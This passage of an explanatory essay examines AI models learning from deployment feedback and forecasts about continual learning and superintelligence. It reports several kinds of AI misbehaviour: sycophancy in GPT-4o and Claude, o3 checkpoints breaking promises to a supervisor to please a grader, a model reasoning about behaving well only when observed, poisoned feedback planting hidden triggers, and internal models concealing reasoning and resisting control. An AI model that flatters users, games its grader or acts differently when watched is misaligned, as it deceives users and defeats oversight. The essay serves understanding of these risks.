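The experiments made susceptible users easy to target. The researchers instructed the software that simulated these users to hint that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and also chose what the users would reward. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are or how easily a model could spot them in ordinary conversations.

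### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Real users' ratings contributed to a milder failure five months later. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

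The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also believed that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

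Some invented numbers show how this can happen. The main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither reward's scores have changed.

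OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release, and the users in it seemed to like the new model. Such tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use, so they measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had reacted well. It later called that decision wrong.

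OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and many things besides the model's responses influence it.

An Anthropic study quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in May 2026 still found sycophancy in 38 percent of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, unusually high rates among the subjects studied. Those figures do not show that user ratings caused Claude's sycophancy.

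### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the trade-off more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a version of Llama 3 to earn heart reactions from people using the Meta AI chatbot. Users put a heart on only about 0.1 percent of messages, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get one. They then combined this model's score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts.

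They assigned users at random to one of three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase in hearts is too large to be chance, but the 9.7 percent increase is less certain. Han and colleagues give a range equivalent to roughly 1 to 19 percent. However, they randomised users, who often send several prompts, and then treated every prompt as independent, so the real margin of error is probably wider.

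Han and colleagues say that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent and safety scores also fell. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals because users rarely reacted to refusals with a heart. Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The most visible change in the responses was a more cheerful tone.

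The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. A satisfied user who is about to leave can prompt both the goodbye and the heart, just as youth led people both to take the cold remedy and to recover. The reward model learned the correlation, and the chatbot then started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one conversation, the most heavily trained version said it repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

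The A/B test does not show whether users gave any hearts because of the goodbyes, since the tone changed at the same time. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts in live tests. A reward model can evidently rank whole chatbots well and still give a message a high score for features that aren't why people like it. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a response also scores high for helpfulness, but they left this to future work.

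### Siding with the grader

The models described so far may have learned tricks that worked, without having any representation of the scoring process. A model that does represent it could work out what will score well in a situation it has never met. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the scoring process rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model whose goal is a high score behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what they intend.

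Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They took checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

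An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a checkpoint from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the grader's influence grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests that used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, the late checkpoints also followed the grader's preference more than the early ones did. Training changed the results comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers.

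These checkpoints had no safety training, so the numbers do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The checkpoints also did not learn from live users. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor during deployment as a grader, and software that turns users' reactions into rewards would also fit their description.

The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues doubt this will work here. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new cases too, so training won't penalise it.

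### Why more varied training may not help

Training agents on more kinds of tasks might even make the problem worse. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a simplified mathematical model to explain how this could happen.

As a rough, invented example, suppose a developer divides 10,000 training attempts evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the particular skills each one requires, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 10. In both cases, it can use all 10,000 attempts to practise the general habit of working out what the grader checks. That habit therefore has a greater advantage over the particular skills when the training covers more kinds of task.

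The result assumes that thinking about the grader raises the reward on average, and that what the model learns by doing so carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The essay also treats the two ways of working as entirely separate, which its author calls unrealistic. One reader objected that a model may need the task-specific skill anyway, so also thinking about the grader would be wasted effort. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

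The essay presents its hypothesis as something for experiments to test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It aims to give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

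Deployment would expose a model to far more kinds of work than most developers can simulate. If the hypothesis is right, this variety should strengthen both reward-seeking and good general habits, such as reading a file before editing it. Which it strengthens more probably depends on the scoring. If one company's software scores every session by the same rules, a model can learn those rules once and exploit them in every session. That would be harder if the reward came from results that differ from job to job, such as whether a parcel arrived or a bug came back.

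Training on live use raises a further problem if a model can reason about its training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that this model occasionally considers, without prompting, whether training will reinforce what it is doing. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals its developers would approve of. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well only when its actions might become training data. Developers do not train on most business sessions, so if such a model could recognize those sessions, it might behave worst in the work companies rely on it for.

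### Users who give false feedback on purpose

Some users may deliberately try to teach a model bad behaviour through their feedback. Williams and colleagues list this poisoning as one reason ratings can mislead, along with users' biases and their limited view of what a chatbot has done. Han and colleagues also describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. They tried filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this barely reduced the bias, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

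Scarce feedback is easier to poison. If people put hearts on 0.1 percent of messages, 10,000 messages about an obscure subject produce about ten genuine hearts. Twenty accounts that each add one would supply two thirds of the total. Across a million messages on all subjects, the same twenty hearts would raise the count by only 2 percent, and a developer watching the overall rate might not notice them.

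Tests before release may also miss what a model has wrongly learned. The therapy chatbot behaved properly with nearly everyone, and a poisoned model could behave normally except when a rare subject or phrase comes up. Cursor's checks on each new checkpoint can catch a general decline in coding ability, but they can find a hidden response only if a test happens to trigger it.

A developer can limit how much any one account influences training, look for groups of accounts that react alike, and keep a separate reward that users cannot affect. It can also rely on reactions that take more effort to fake, such as keeping an agent's code in a working project for a month instead of clicking a heart. None of these measures prevents all manipulation, and strict filters may also remove honest users with unusual needs, whose sessions can be the most informative.

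Randomising the agent's actions does not solve this problem, because the developer would then have a sound measurement of how attackers react.

### Real causal knowledge about the wrong effects

Many of these failures are evidence against the claim that language models cannot learn what their own actions cause. Composer learned in training, from how the scoring software responded to its actions, that a broken tool call avoids a bad score. This was true, and Composer could hardly have learned it from text, because it was a fact about Cursor's own system.

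As with Tab, though, user ratings teach a model how likely users are to approve of an action, P(approved | x, do(a)), rather than how likely the action is to work, P(works | x, do(a)). In the booking task, claiming success raised the chance of approval while the chance of a booking stayed at zero. A sceptic can fairly reply that knowing what users approve of is not the causal knowledge that text was supposed to lack.

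The goodbyes from Meta's model are a different kind of error. The reward model learned from old logs which messages people had liked, but not whether the goodbyes had contributed. Training on deployment data thus reproduced the mistake described in the original objection.

The o3 experiment raises a difficulty for the sceptical view. The checkpoints had read documents describing how a grader punished or rewarded broken promises, but they had no experience of such a grader. The late checkpoint still changed its actions to suit the description. The model could learn from text alone what its actions would bring about, and reinforcement learning seems to have made it more inclined to act on that information.

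Rewards track success more closely when they include facts that the user cannot see. If the developer had checked the airline's records, it would have penalized the false claim of a booking, however pleased the user was. But the developer would also need the airline's permission to train on those records.

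## How fast deployment could widen agents' experience

How fast agents can learn from deployment depends on how often the developer updates the model, how long results take to appear, and how quickly agents enter new kinds of work. Updates can already come very fast, as Cursor's five-hour cycle shows. An airline's records show at once whether a booking exists, but many important results take months to appear. Both the wait for results and the move into new kinds of work depend on customers, courts and markets, which a developer can't speed up by buying more processors.

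### 876 updates before one result

Cursor's five-hour cycle works because users react within about an hour. Reactions to longer jobs will be slower, but Jackson and colleagues expect them to be clearer because the user will be judging a finished job rather than a single edit.

Suppose an agent drafts a contract with a supplier, and it takes six months to find out whether the supplier delivers on time. A five-hour cycle would produce about 876 new versions of the model before the result arrived.

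| Time until the result | Updates in the meantime | Rounds of trial and result in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours | 1 | 8,760 |
| One week | 34 | 261 |
| 30 days | 144 | 61 |
| Six months | 876 | 10 |
| Two years | 3,504 | 2 |

The last column counts how often a developer can try something, see the result, and use it to decide what to try next. If agents draft new contracts every day, results also arrive every day after the first six months. A delay therefore limits the number of these rounds much more than the amount of data.

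A late result is still evidence about contracts, whichever version of the model wrote the clause, but the current version may now rarely write that clause. If each update made the clause 0.1 percent less likely, the newest version would write it 42 percent as often as the original did. At 1 percent per update, that figure would be about 0.015 percent, and the formula for reusing old logs would give the result almost no weight.

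### Growth in agent use and task length

Some groups are using agents far more than they did a few months ago. Patel cites figures OpenAI published in September 2026 on the 10 percent of its researchers who use AI the most. Their use of internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August, doubling roughly every month. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

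Both figures describe staff at AI companies, so they show rapid growth in work agents already do a lot of. Cursor, whose customers are also programmers, wrote in March of 10- to 100-fold increases in the text that models process in use.

The tasks that AI models can complete are also getting longer. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. On its original chart, the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

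Task length that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Agents may work faster than people, but if the time an agent spends on each task also grew eightfold, it would finish an eighth as many tasks per day. Agent use would then have to grow eightfold to keep the number of final results constant. Each result would also depend on more decisions, which makes credit assignment harder.

Neither trend measures how quickly agents enter new kinds of work. That depends partly on whether they do the work well enough for people to delegate it, and the latest tests are discouraging for work that requires judgment. METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee,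 including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### "The Goodhart Singularity"

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI that can do AI research and improves itself inside a data centre would mostly get better at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Many researchers instead expect such a system to improve until it outperforms people at everything.

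Reed begins by observing that models become good at what they can practise. Practice requires records of people doing the task, and for most tasks the internet has only descriptions and advice. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. No similar archive exists for negotiating with a militia or closing an investment round. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

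He thinks learning more from each example would not help when there are no relevant examples. He also gives two reasons why simulation cannot supply the missing experience. First, researchers in a data centre cannot check whether success in a simulation reflects the real skill. Even in programming, he notes, a project's human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers' preferences become known only when they face real choices, so even a perfect simulator would lack the facts it needed.

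Reed concludes that broad competence will require slow, expensive work in the real world, in what he calls "serial time". He allows that an AI company could run its own factories or businesses to collect the data, but that would also be slow. He admits that the essay makes its claims boldly and often flippantly. It does not estimate how much contact with the world would be enough.

### Three replies

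Millions of agents can gain experience in parallel, but this helps less when each lesson builds on the last. Suppose that running a certain business well requires five discoveries, each of which takes six months to confirm. If developers can test all five separately, enough agents could confirm them all in the first six months. If each discovery makes sense only after the one before, confirming all five will take two and a half years, regardless of the number of agents.

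A reader of Reed's essay doubted that the obstacle was real, because companies will keep deploying agents in the easiest industries first. The reader added that a model's ability to generalise can improve suddenly after enough training, and that nobody knows how much training that takes.

Another reply is that skills from simulated training will transfer. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calls this AI companies' main bet. They train agents in thousands of environments, on millions of tasks that a computer can check, hoping to instill general habits such as working through errors for weeks. Larger contexts, which Lambert also counts on, could then let an agent learn a new job within a single session.

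Patel was not convinced. Amodei had told him that models may do worse when they handle longer contexts in use than in training. Patel took this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not fully prepare a model for long ones, though he conceded that he might be reading too much into it.

Training on one kind of task can improve a model at another. Froger and colleagues trained a model on smartphone tasks, and it improved most at programming. But the Epoch and METR results show that transfer still falls well short in ordinary professional work, even for models related to those now solving famous math problems. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

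The last reply is that future models will need far fewer examples. A clinic might see 20 patients a month with a particular condition and give them a treatment whose results take six months. An agent that needs 400 cases would have all its results after 26 months. One that needs 40 would have them after eight, because the clinic would see enough patients in two months instead of 20, but the last results would still take six months to arrive.

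Reed objects that nobody could develop such a learner in isolation, because they would need varied real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Patel answered a similar objection on 24 November 2026. He suggested measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that learning methods tend to be general, citing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented for translation but which also works for generating images.

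These tests partly answer Reed's objection, since none of them needs customers. But a game shows the score almost immediately, while the results of a supplier contract take longer to appear. A model could be excellent at learning from quick, clear results and still learn poorly from late, ambiguous ones. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for jobs with slow results and weakest for work like programming, where results come quickly.

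### Forecasts that need deployment and forecasts that do not

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning new things without losing old ones, a "huge huge problem" and predicted that researchers would not solve it within a few years. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

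Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also expected a new age of research to begin in 2026, after five years of progress from scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Amodei and Sutskever disagreed about how hard the problem was, and neither claimed in these statements that deployment would solve it.

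In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term". He argued that if AI that learns like a human were close, companies would have little reason to teach models to use a web browser or Excel one skill at a time.

In his June 2026 essay, he imagines that by the end of 2027 models would improve mainly through experience in deployment. An agent could work beside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train what the agent had learned into the weights. The agent would become competent at work close to what it already knew, do that work, and then move on to the next neighbouring field. A single weekly rating contains very little information, so the method relies on the model learning the right things during the week.

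By 13 November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence sooner, and through automated AI research instead. AI research has results that a computer can check, and he thinks AI will soon match the best human researchers at it. After three months inside Anthropic, METR had concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI. Patel thinks automated research could produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

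Critics replied that AI research still needs outside data to define what counts as progress. Patel pointed to a study he had funded of how training on text improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did, but the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers, who needed no expertise in other fields, found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. The study was about pretraining, though, so it is little evidence of how an agent learns to run a business.

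In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects the need for large amounts of data to "melt away" once AI does all AI research. In the same discussion, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubts that better software alone could sustain rapid progress with a fixed number of processors and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could leave humans with little chance of competing.

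| Forecast | Expectation | Does it need learning from customers' use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reed, May 2026 | Broad superintelligence only after wide deployment, with no date | Yes |
| Patel, June 2026 | Deployment is the main source of improvement by the end of 2027 | Yes |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least equals the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 | No, automated research comes first |
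| Christiano, November 2026 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, unless developers slow down | No |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50 percent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | No |
| Erdil, November 2026 | About a 20 percent chance of the same, with a median of 2040 for full automation | Not for the early scenario |

Erdil's dates seem to have moved earlier too. When he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching the company Mechanize, the first section of their interview with Patel was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". His 2040 median would leave agents many years to learn from deployment, but he did not make the forecast conditional on such learning.

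The earliest forecasts all rely on agents doing AI research, where they can get results quickly and the company owns the data. This is also a kind of deployment, since the agents do real work for the company's staff. Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. If the early forecasts are right, learning from outside customers will matter less for reaching superintelligence than for adapting it to particular jobs.

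### More users, more data, more users

If models learn mainly from deployment, the company with the best model could pull further ahead. People would use it more and for harder work, and their feedback would improve it further. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* predicts that this will increase the rewards of leading.

The strength of the effect depends on how quickly the value of extra data falls. Suppose that a model's error rate is proportional to n^(−0.3), as in the earlier example, where n is now the number of sessions it has learned from. A company with 60 percent of all sessions would make 11 percent fewer errors than a rival with 40 percent. If that attracted enough users to raise its share to 75 percent, it would make 28 percent fewer errors than the rival. But it would need ten times the rival's data to make half as many errors. The leader pulls away only if users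 respond strongly to fairly small differences in quality.

Patel also expects companies to release models sooner. During the four months that Anthropic used Mythos internally before releasing it, a competitor's weaker model could have been learning from the public, with time for about 576 five-hour updates. But in work where results take six months, the competitor would have seen none by the time Mythos came out.

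Customers could also find it harder to switch providers. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. But if an agent had spent many months learning how a company works, Patel says, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the provider could charge more. Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

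The customers have some power because they hold the records of the work. Reed thinks they underestimate what those records are worth, and he expects this to matter especially in Europe, which has a lot of industrial and scientific data. He also thinks AI companies might respond by taking over whole lines of business so they no longer have to ask anyone for data.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

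In November 2026, some people at the leading AI companies were arguing against early release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said researchers had struggled in tests to contain or control unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Some staff wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

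OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. An internal model can still act on the company's systems, so its mistakes can have real consequences.

If the strongest models stayed inside the company, developers would get most of their broad experience from weaker public ones. They could train a stronger model on those logs, but the logs would not include the results of actions that only the stronger model would think of. As a compromise, some insiders favour keeping the models inside the company and letting outsiders use them through products for business, science or mathematics. That would bring in some varied experience, but the company would choose which kinds.

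An internal-only policy would not slow automated AI research in the same way, so it would delay the future Patel described in his June essay much more than the one he described in November.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers usually test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it, assuming its weights will then stay fixed. If a safety evaluation takes two weeks and the model changes every five hours, the results will apply to a version that is 67 updates old. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that with models that keep learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Stephanie Chan explains in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many methods for evaluating and aligning models also assume a single base model that does not change.

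Even a small risk per update adds up. If each update had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a dangerous behaviour, a model updated every five hours would have a 16 percent chance of acquiring at least one within a year. Cursor's checks on each checkpoint could miss such a behaviour if it was rare or hidden, especially if the model concealed its reasoning. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes done this.

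Patel proposes that governments replace the single test before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. He also cites the problem as a reason not to write safety rules into law now, while the technology is changing so fast. Monthly inspections would still leave 144 versions between visits, so inspectors would have to check how the company updates and monitors its model as well as how the current version behaves.

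A developer could also update less often. How much this would slow learning depends on how long results take to arrive. With monthly updates, a coding assistant that learns from reactions within the hour would miss 143 of every 144 chances to improve. An agent that learns from six-month contracts would lose very little, and the developer would have a month to test each version.
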